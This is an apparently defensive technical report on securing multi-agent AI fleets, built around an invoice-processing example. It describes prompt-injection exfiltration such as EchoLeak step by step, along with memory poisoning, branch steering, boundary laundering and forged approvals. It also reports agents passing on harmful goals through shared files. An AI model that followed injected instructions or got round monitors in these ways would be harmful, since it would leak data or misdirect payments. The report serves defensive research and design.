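Removing a false memory completely means finding everything that came from it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include messages derived from the deleted content, and proposes recording each message's provenance to make this possible. Even with a single assistant, users have to delete data in several places. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes, for example, that ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. In a fleet, agents may also have stored their own versions of the data. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a correction may reach one agent while another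 keeps a rule it derived from the false entry, and the agent that sends the correction may have no right to change the memory that holds that rule.

Turning off shared memory doesn't necessarily stop data from spreading between agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

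### The data path in EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how data can get from a company's files to an outsider. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail and the company's documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that data could leave in four steps:

1. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material.
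3. Following the instructions, Copilot put some of that material into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software loaded the address automatically, which delivered the data to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so this was a demonstrated route and not a known theft.

EchoLeak involved one assistant, which had the whole lethal trifecta in a single record. In a fleet, one agent could search the mail and another the documents, so the attacker's text and the confidential material would first be combined in the orchestrator. Whether the attack still worked would depend on what the mail agent sent to the orchestrator. A short list of fixed fields, such as sender, date and amount, would leave little room for instructions, while a free-text summary could include them. The last step would be the same in either design, because the software that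 displays the answer would still load the address. The fleet would also leave extra copies of the confidential material in its messages and logs.

### When separate contexts protect data

Dividing data between agents can still make it safer. An attacker who hijacks a general agent can try to extract everything in its record, which in a typical *AgentLeak* task would be up to 29 private fields. A worker that had received only the three fields it needed could reveal at most those three. If the coordinator forwards all 29 to the worker, the separation gives no protection.

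The study gives some direct support for separation, since final answers leaked data in 27.2% of two-agent runs, compared with 43.2% of single-agent runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator's more structured instructions may explain part of the difference.

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers varied the distance between the agent with the secrets and the agent trying to get them. They gave one agent a document with invented personal details and had another, the attacker, ask for information as if the shared task required it. The remaining agents were honest. Teams of four, five or six agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, and most of the leaked details came out in the first three. The table shows the percentage of personal details that the attacker recovered in teams of six, averaged over different positions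 for the two agents.

| Topology | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Star with links between neighbours | 23.6 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Star | 23.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

With Llama and DeepSeek, agents connected in a mesh leaked the most and agents connected in a chain leaked the least. The GPT-4o models leaked so little that their rankings are almost meaningless. The test used only 104 personal details in 25 tasks.

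Distance seems to explain most of the pattern. When an agent at one end of the Llama chain held the secrets, an attacker next to it recovered 21.8% of them. The share fell to 13.5% at two links, 6.4% at three, 3.5% at four and 1.3% at five. Neighbours in the chain leaked about as much to each other as agents in the mesh did, so the chain protected data only by keeping most agents further apart.

The invoice fleet is a star with the orchestrator at its centre, so any two specialists are two links apart. In the Llama star, an attacker two links from the target recovered 12.8% of the details, compared with 26.0% for an attacker at the centre. Keeping specialists from contacting each other directly therefore helps, but the orchestrator remains the most damaging agent for an attacker to compromise.

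Separate contexts protect data only if the storage is separate too. If all five agents use the same account to reach one shared folder, each can read the others' files, however little their messages contain. Separation may also make an agent less likely to recognise a harmful request, because it sees less of the task. The invoice company could get much of the benefit of separation by giving each agent a memory that the others can't read, and by having ordinary software pass on only the supplier's name, invoice number, order number, amount and bank account from the mail reader's report.

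## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Restricting the mail reader's report to a few fields limits what an attacker can pass on, even if the attacker fully controls the reader's model. More generally, security engineers can assume that some agent will be hijacked and ask what the ordinary software around it can still prevent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model can request anything, but separate code, called a reference monitor, checks each request and refuses any that violate a policy.

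This works only if the policy is right, the monitor checks every request and attackers can't tamper with the monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it exempted one that seemed harmless. According to the position paper, instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to leak passwords and keys through that command.

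### Why filters alone are insufficient

A filter is software, often another model, that looks for signs of an attack in what an agent reads or requests. Filters catch many known attacks, but their effectiveness varies. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a language model that judged requests cut the attack success rate from 16.8% to zero on one benchmark, but only from 33.3% to 24.2% on another.

A filter has to recognise an attack, but the attacker chooses what the attack looks like. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that a filter forces the attacker to deceive two models instead of one, which is harder but not impossible. An attacker who knows about the filter can adapt to it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent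 defences. A filter is still worth having if it adds little overhead, because it reduces the number of attacks that reach the next safeguard.

### Separating readers from actors

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text should not be able to trigger any consequential action. One way to do this is to have one agent read the text and another act, with strict limits on what passes between them. Both agents have limited tools and permissions, and the reader is also limited in what it can output.

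In one example, a company wants to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to its accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Another agent then emails the files marked yes. A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same result with an ordinary fake invoice.

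For tasks that need more than a yes-or-no answer, Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A *quarantined* model with no tools processes the untrusted text, and ordinary software stores its answer under a label such as "address 1". A *privileged* model, which has the tools, can call a tool to send a message to "address 1" without reading the address, and the software fills it in. The address could still be the attacker's, so the pattern protects the choice of actions better than the data used in them.

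Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a very strict separation at Microsoft. Their agent, running on GPT-4o, could pass stored text from one tool to another, but no model could read it. They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded, and none succeeded against the strict one. Without attacks, however, the strict agent's average completion rate across the four areas was 47%, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent, because many tasks require a model to read the text.

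### Fixing the plan first

In the plan-then-execute pattern, an agent chooses its actions from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. If asked to send today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. This protection assumes that the user's request isn't malicious.

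The timing of the restrictions matters. Dongol used proof-checking software to verify that an agent is protected if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could call. Injected instructions can then leak only what the planned task could have revealed anyway. If the agent instead reads a stranger's email, then a confidential record, and only then loses its ability to send mail, an injection in the email can make it send the record before the tool is removed. Removing the tool after the email but before the record isn't enough either, because the agent may remember confidential data from earlier work.

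The proof covers leaks from a single agent, where each injection triggers one call, but not false payments or fleets. It also doesn't show that the agent is useful, since an agent that can do nothing would satisfy it too. For example, an agent that has to answer the email it has just read can't give up its email tool.

A person's approval can safely restore such a tool only if the approval is specific. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the software then allows the next message of any kind. An injection uses this permission to send private data, and the real reply is never sent. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the software refuses the injected message. Likewise, staff at an invoice company should approve "pay £4,200 to this supplier for this order" rather than "use the payment tool".

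Planning ahead is much harder when an agent works through a computer screen, where a pop-up or login page can appear at any time. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan with branches for these possibilities. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

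Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches by using false information to make the agent take a permitted but harmful path, which is called *branch steering*. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dealing with cookie notices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes asking the user whenever a decision would depend only on untrusted content. An invoice plan that paid immediately "if the invoice is urgent" would contain such a decision, because the supplier writes the invoice.

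### Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan doesn't control the data inside each action. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and checking them before the agent acts. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. Each piece of data gets a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it.
2. Combined data gets the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.
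3. The software hides untrusted text from the planning model, which can ask a quarantined model questions about it.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. A consequential action must have a trusted basis, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

The planner can learn something from untrusted text if the answer has a fixed form, such as yes or no. A single yes can't contain hidden instructions, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. Acting on the answer is reasonable for a question like "does this email ask for a meeting?" but dangerous for "did the purchasing manager approve this charge?", because the attacker needs only a false yes.

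With the checks on, no attack in AgentDojo achieved what the policies were meant to prevent, though Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only changed the wording of a permitted message. FIDES completed about 50% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for one without them. The paper's headline gain of 8% is over the ordinary agent with checks, so it doesn't mean that the checks improved performance.

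Many of the banking tasks that failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to block. An invoice is also a file that comes from outside and contains a request for payment, so the invoice company needs a trusted source for the payment details before such a system will let it pay.

### CaMeL, and why it fails across agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with data tracking. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model handles the untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. The policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone not allowed to read it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent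 Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that a fleet can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They asked a fleet to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained an injected instruction to send the details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its plan included an email to the attacker.

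The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and any data from tools, which the planner cannot see and which keeps a record of its origin. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on a tool's output.

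They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among specialised agents, with 949 attacks per model and set-up. Attack success averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got through CaMeL in individual agents were cases of boundary laundering. Without CaMeL, success rates differed widely between models, with attacks succeeding 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak for newer models.

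On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Some tasks failed because the agents discovered too late that they needed another step. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the orchestrator's program continued as normal.

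The guarantee covers only fleets in which each agent takes orders from one other agent, and it doesn't extend to shared memory or direct messages between specialists. Attackers can still use branch steering, and the interpreter can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data. The tests ran without data policies, so they show that attackers couldn't add actions, but not that the data in the permitted actions was safe.

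### The price on smaller models

These designs need a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data. This is a problem for companies that want to run narrow jobs on small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. It tested each model with 929 attacks per defence.

| Defence | What the model writes | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
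|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16.7% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permitted actions | 4.9% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls | 3.1% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 1.5% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 0.1% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Proposed actions, which fixed rules then check | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

When models wrote their own lists of permitted actions, their mistakes let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. When they wrote CaMeL programs, their mistakes mostly made the task fail. One 8-billion-parameter model produced no working program in 68% of cases. CaMeL was safe but not very useful on these models, and it used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that larger models should do better, but the overhead remains. For agents that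 browse the web on current models, *SPIDES* (2026) estimates that information-flow control raised the cost per task from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

CapLite uses fixed rules, rather than the model, to decide which actions are allowed. The model must commit to every action that changes something before it reads any tool result, and the rules allow the action only if its recipient, amount and destination appear in the user's own request. None of the 13,935 attacks tested succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent. However, the rules don't restrict the text of a message, and many tasks failed because the small models tested planned badly.

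CapLite also has to ask the user whenever a payee or an amount appears only in a document. At the invoice company, this would happen nearly every time, because the purpose of reading an invoice is to find out whom to pay and how much. The company could adapt the rule to also accept values from its own purchase orders and supplier records.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline that a developer can apply without a special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

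- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An email assistant that summarises strangers' messages and can read the whole mailbox would therefore have to get approval before sending anything, or write only to trusted recipients. An agent's combination of capabilities may also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal records.

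Meta claims only that the rule reduces the most severe effects of injection, and warns that people may approve requests without reading them. It reports no measurements of security or usefulness, so the rule is better seen as a design checklist than as a tested defence. The main drawback is how much human attention it requires. If the invoice company handles 10,000 invoices a month and a person spends one minute approving each, approvals take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. A clerk who approves invoices all day is also likely to stop checking them closely.

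The rule can mislead if a company applies it to each agent separately. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions that look harmless on their own can combine across agents, and that an agent without access to something may still be able to approve another agent's access to it. The invoice fleet's orchestrator has such indirect power over payments, so the company should count the properties along the whole path from the supplier's email to the bank.

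### A compromised reviewer and a blocked action

Many fleets rely on a reviewing agent to approve risky actions. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the reviewer fails. The test system has four parts with narrow roles. A Supervisor passes on the task, a Researcher finds and summarises documents, a Validator decides whether to approve the action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 emails. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

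The researchers wrote 60 tasks, of which 24 were unsafe, and ran each three times per condition. They used two attacks:

- *Memory poisoning* replaces the Validator with a compromised routine that writes a forged approval into the system's shared record. The attacker also has the secret key for signing approvals.
- *Agent hijacking* plants a document that falsely says the action has already been approved. The Researcher summarises the document, and the Validator reads the summary without knowing where it came from.

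In the protected version, before acting, the Executor checks for a signed, single-use token tied to the task and queries a *policy oracle*, which is ordinary code that checks whether the rules permit the action.

Safin and colleagues measured the reviewer separately from the outcome. Their *judgment bypass rate* is the share of unsafe tasks under attack in which the Validator's review was skipped or ended in a wrongful approval:

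judgment bypass rate = bypassed reviews / unsafe tasks under attack.

The table compares it with how often an unsafe action took place and how often the system blocked a legitimate task.

| Attack | Protection | Judgment bypass rate | Unsafe actions carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Token and policy oracle | 100% | 0% | 0% |
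| Agent hijacking | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | Token and policy oracle | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking | Token, policy oracle and Observer | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

Memory poisoning bypassed the Validator every time by design, but the Executor still refused every unsafe action. To find out why, the researchers tested the Executor's two checks separately, running the 60 tasks once for each. The token alone was no better than no protection, while the policy oracle alone worked as well as both together. The token failed because the attacker had the signing key and could produce a valid token for any action. A signature shows who issued an approval, but not whether the rules permit the action. The token should stop forgeries by an attacker without the key, though the study didn't test this.

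The study found zero unsafe actions, but the policy oracle at first used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so it could hardly be wrong. The researchers then wrote a separate list of which actions may touch which records, and the result stayed at zero. However, they also wrote the tasks, and the list agreed with all 60 labels. The study shows that a correct policy still prevents unsafe actions when the reviewer is compromised, but a company would have to write a correct policy for much messier work.

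Hijacking caused no unsafe actions even without protection. The planted claim was so conspicuous that it made the Validator reject more tasks, including about half of the legitimate ones. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% is probably chance, because neither the token nor the oracle affects the Validator's decision.

The researchers then added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the summary. This gave the Validator less reason to reject everything, and the number of blocked legitimate tasks fell from 53 to 8 out of 108. The Validator also approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, up from none, and the policy oracle stopped all three. The system therefore relied more on the policy oracle than before. A subtler claim would be harder to remove and might fool the Validator more often.

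### Whether a separate guard agent helps

The Observer had a different job from the Validator, so its success doesn't show that dividing one security decision between several agents improves that decision. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tests this more directly, though the attackers are people sending web requests rather than hijacked agents. BACGuard sits in front of a web application and blocks users from opening or changing records that aren't theirs.

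Dividing the decision among several agents seemed to help at first. On a deliberately vulnerable test application, a single guard agent blocked 83% of attacks but also 7.9% of legitimate requests. A guard with separate agents for detecting attacks and deciding how to respond blocked every attack and only 0.7% of legitimate requests. A hybrid version, which used fixed rules wherever possible, blocked every attack and no legitimate requests.

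But the single agent also had less information. Ndebugre therefore merged the hybrid's detecting and deciding agents into one and changed nothing else. The merged version performed identically on all six applications, because neither version used those agents. BACGuard looked up each record's owner in the application's database and used fixed rules to settle every incoming request. A standard policy engine given the same facts made the same decisions. The test therefore doesn't support dividing the decision, though it can't show that dividing never helps, because the agents made no decisions in either version.

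Only one case needed a model, in which the application accepted a request and its response exposed another user's data. A guard agent is sensible there because a rule about requests can't catch the exposure, though Ndebugre notes that other kinds of response check might work too.

Using rules first was also cheaper and faster. For 55 requests, the hybrid made about four model calls and cost $0.003, while the multi-agent guard made 65 calls and cost $0.067. A typical decision took the hybrid about a millisecond and the multi-agent guard 2.9 seconds.

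For a fleet, this suggests checking actions against facts and rules first, and using a guard agent only for what they can't settle. Monitors reduced harmful actions in the ORBIT tests by Hagag and colleagues, so a guard can add protection. The guard should be able to stop an action but not authorise one that the rules forbid, because an attacker may be able to deceive it too.

### The invoice fleet, redesigned

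To apply these rules to its invoice fleet, the company fixes the sequence of steps in advance and replaces most of the agents that take actions with ordinary programs.

| Part of the fleet | New design | What an attacker could still do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Reads one invoice at a time with an empty record and no other tools, and fills in five fields | Misreport or delay that invoice |
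| Supplier-lookup agent | Reads the supplier's name and returns a supplier number from the database, or "none" | Choose the wrong supplier |
| Orchestrator | A program that runs the same steps for every invoice | Choose between the steps the program allows, by supplying false data |
| Ledger agent | A program that looks for a matching order and delivery | Have a genuine debt recorded against the wrong invoice |
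| Payment agent | A program that pays an approved ledger entry | Get a genuine debt paid at the wrong time |

The two remaining agents run on models but have narrow tools, permissions and outputs. The lookup agent still needs a model because suppliers use trading names, and the name field could contain an injection. If the injection works, the agent can do no more than return a wrong number.

The ledger program uses the invoice data only to check that the order belongs to the supplier, that the warehouse has recorded the delivery, that the amounts agree and that nobody has paid the bill already. The payment program then takes the amount from the order and the bank account from the supplier's record, and applies the daily limit to the whole company. If the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file, it can stop the payment but cannot redirect it.

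The forged approval described earlier now fails because there is no field for the sentence saying that the purchasing manager approved the charge, and the program doesn't pay without a purchase order. The protection still depends on the company's own records, so the program will send the money if an attacker can change a supplier's bank details or create false records of an order and delivery.

A general agent using the same payment program would have just as much difficulty paying a false invoice, so most of the protection against false payments comes from the program, not from having several agents. Separation still protects other data, because an injection in the general agent could expose the mailbox and supplier database, while the redesigned mail reader can reveal only the attacker's own invoice.

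### Tasks that become harder

The redesigned fleet handles a routine invoice well, but it can no longer use information that doesn't fit the five fields, such as a supplier's note about a late delivery. The company could add a yes-or-no field for unusual terms and send any invoice marked yes to a person. An attacker could use this field to waste the staff's time but not to get paid.

People have to handle other work because its instructions come from the supplier. An emergency repair may have no purchase order, and a new supplier has no record. If an existing supplier changes banks, an employee has to confirm the new account through a contact already on file. A statement that covers a dozen invoices and two credits requires a longer plan with more branches. Answering suppliers' emails is also harder, because the agent that reads the question shouldn't have unrestricted control over the reply.

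The staff time required depends on how common these cases are. If 5% of 10,000 monthly invoices need a person for three minutes each, the reviews take 25 hours a month. At 30%, they take 150 hours, and the company has automated much less than it hoped. The reviewer also needs to see the order, the delivery record and the exact payment, because an agent's summary could repeat the attacker's claim.

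The company can reduce this work by accepting a limited loss. For example, it could pay invoices under £100 from known suppliers without an order, up to £2,000 a month in total. A dishonest supplier could steal at most £2,000 a month this way, and the company can compare that figure with the wages it saves.

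## Identity and delegated authority

A payment program can check that an order and a delivery exist, but it must also verify that the request came from the company's fleet and that someone entitled to spend the money allowed it. *Authentication* establishes who is calling. *Authorisation* determines whether that caller may do what it asks. *Delegation* links the caller to the person or agent whose authority it is using and sets how much of that authority it receives.

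Even if the payment agent proves its identity and the company's rules let it pay suppliers on file, that doesn't show that the finance manager wanted this week's invoices paid. This applies whether the agent runs on a model or, as in the redesigned fleet, is an ordinary program. In this section, "narrow" describes permissions, including how long they last.

### What a shared account hides

The simplest set-up gives all five agents one service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. The bank sees only that account, so its log can't show which agent asked for a transfer or on whose behalf. The account also needs every permission that any of the five agents needs, and cancelling it stops all five.

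Alternatively, the company could copy the finance manager's token to the agents. A token is data that a service accepts as evidence of permission, so the bank would record every payment as the manager's. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) points out that the log entry looks the same whether an agent, a script or someone with a stolen session made the request. The agents could also do everything else the manager is allowed to do, such as approve salaries.

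Both set-ups usually rely on bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) advise against one common kind, the static API key. These keys are in effect fixed passwords for software. They don't identify the agent, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The six engineers, from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, wrote their proposal as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

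### An identity for each agent

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a *workload*, meaning a running piece of software, and give each one exactly one identifier. Companies can already do this with SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. When the payment agent starts, a separate program checks evidence about it, such as which machine it is running on. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the program issues a credential with the agent's name, a cryptographic key and an early expiry date, and renews it automatically. They also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials.

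SPIFFE identifies running software, so five agents inside one program share an identity unless the company runs them separately. It also can't detect a hijacking, because a payment agent under an attacker's control still has the right credential.

Tying tokens to an agent's key makes stolen tokens much less useful. An authorisation server, the software that issues tokens, can put a fingerprint of the key in the token. The agent must then prove that it has the key whenever it uses the token, so an attacker who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key. The two standard ways to do this are mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they connect, and DPoP, in which the caller attaches a signed proof to each request.

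### One payment in three steps

Suppose the packaging supplier's invoice for £4,200 has passed the ledger's checks. The company runs an authorisation server and a payment service, and only the payment service holds the bank credential. The table uses invented limits to show one way to pass on the finance manager's authority.

| | Manager's grant | Orchestrator's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
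| Holder | Accounts application, which starts the fleet | Orchestrator | Payment agent |
| Acts for | Finance manager | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Permission | Pay suppliers on file, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 in total | Request payment of this morning's invoices, up to £5,000 each | Pay £4,200 to the packaging supplier for one ledger entry |
| Lifetime | Until 18:00 | 30 minutes | Two minutes, one use |

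1. *The manager's grant.* The manager signs in to the authorisation server and approves the day's limits. The server checks the manager's identity and right to approve such payments, as well as the accounts application's own credential. It then gives the application a token.
2. *The orchestrator's token.* The application asks the server to exchange its token for a narrower one for the orchestrator. The server checks that the application holds the right key, that the grant is still in force and that the new permission lies within the old one. The new token names both the manager and the orchestrator.
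3. *The payment agent's token.* The orchestrator asks for a token for the payment agent. After checking the orchestrator's key and token, the server takes the payee and amount from the ledger entry, not from the orchestrator's message.

The payment agent then sends its request with the third token. The payment service checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the agent's key. It also checks that the token is meant for this service, that the payee and amount match exactly, and that nobody has used the token before. If all the checks pass, the service makes the payment.

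The exchanges in the second and third steps can use OAuth Token Exchange. OAuth is the family of standards behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, and Token Exchange lets software trade one token for another that records who is acting for whom. It doesn't require the new token to have narrower permissions, so the company has to configure its server to enforce that.

The third token resembles a *transaction token*, a signed, short-lived record of one transaction. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds an ordinary access token in a log file and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. A transaction token would prevent this because it is valid only for the original transaction and its details. However, transaction tokens are designed for calls within a single trust domain, such as one company's own systems (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher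 and Kasselman, 2026, *Transaction Tokens*). An outside bank would require a different credential, so the payment service holds one.

A limit on each token doesn't limit the total amount the tokens authorise, just as a limit on each payment agent doesn't limit the total the agents can spend. When the server issues a token, it therefore has to deduct that token's limit from the £20,000 that the manager approved for the day.

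### Expiry, cancellation and larger payments

If the payment agent's token expires before use, the payment service refuses the request and the orchestrator asks for another token. If the orchestrator's token has expired too, the accounts application can obtain a new one under the manager's grant. After 18:00, the manager has to approve a new grant.

Retries can cause double payments if the bank makes the transfer but its reply gets lost. The used token can't authorise another transfer, but a new token for the same invoice could. The payment service therefore also has to refuse a second payment for the same ledger entry.

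Cancelling a grant may not take effect everywhere at once. If the manager cancels at 10:00, the server can immediately refuse to issue more tokens. But a payment service that checks tokens without contacting the server will accept one issued at 9:59 until it expires at 10:01. If the token lasted eight hours, the service could accept it until 17:59.

The payment service could check every token with the authorisation server, but payments would then stop whenever the server was down. It could also subscribe to cancellation notices. Kasselman and colleagues' draft requires services that receive such a notice to stop using saved tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. The draft also treats short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Revocation cannot reverse a transfer that the bank has already made.

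A £7,500 invoice would exceed the manager's limit, so the fleet would have to pause and ask for approval. The draft requires the authorisation server to issue a grant that other services can verify, so clicking "approve" in the agent's own window isn't enough. The server could send the request to the manager's phone. According to the draft, the existing protocol for phone approvals doesn't suit requests that come up partway through a task, and this may need more design work.

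### What MCP and A2A require

The July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), set out in *Authorization* (2026), make authorisation optional. A web-based MCP service that uses it must check that each token was issued specifically for that service and must reject expired tokens. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a service from passing a token it received to another service. The accounting system, for example, can't reuse the ledger agent's token at the payment service and must obtain its own.

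When a token lacks a permission, the MCP service can name the missing one and the agent's software can request a new token. The rules recommend that this request also include the earlier permissions. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as useful for long-running work, and it does avoid repeated interruptions. But an agent's token can then gain permissions as the work goes on and keep ones the agent no longer needs. An invoice company would do better to start each batch of invoices with a new token.

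A2A's Agent Cards can carry a signature, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, urges developers to check it. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since its publisher signed it, but it doesn't prove that the card describes the agent accurately.

Since version 1.0, an A2A agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation, and each agent can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Ghumare advises sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent along the chain could read one sent back through the messages.

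A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to cancel it. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that began at Cisco, points out that A2A requests also have no field for the action the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to work it out from ordinary text. A rule that lets the orchestrator request payments but not refunds therefore can't be checked reliably until the payment agent calls a tool. AGNTCY suggests adding a field in which callers declare the action. The declaration should only restrict what a caller may do, since otherwise a hijacked agent could claim permissions it doesn't have.

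### Four adversaries and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how well existing systems control delegated authority when an attacker decides everything an agent's model writes. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose. They consider four adversaries:

- *Confused deputy*: an attacker tricks an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds.
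- *Token theft*: an attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere.
- *Privilege escalation*: injected text makes an agent obtain or use permissions its task doesn't need.
- *Compromised subagent*: an attacker controls a subagent that received too much authority.

They derive eight requirements from these and rate MCP's rules and eight other standards against each one, based on their own reading of the specifications.

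| Requirement | In the invoice fleet | MCP's rules | Standards that can meet it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every token leads back to the manager's grant | Partial | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Narrowing | No agent can pass on more authority than it has | None | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Binding to the holder | A stolen token fails elsewhere | Partial | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
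| Short lifetime | The payment token lasts minutes | Full | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Key rotation | Agents' keys change automatically | Partial or none | SPIFFE |
| Revocation | A cancelled grant soon stops working everywhere | Partial or none | None |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each payment to its chain of delegation | Partial or none | None |
| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary software makes the decision | Partial | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

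Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats in which any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them. OpenID Connect is a standard for signing in users. The paper's tables disagree with each other about MCP on three requirements, which are marked "Partial or none". By these ratings, no standard fully provides revocation or audit, the two capabilities a company would need most after an attack.

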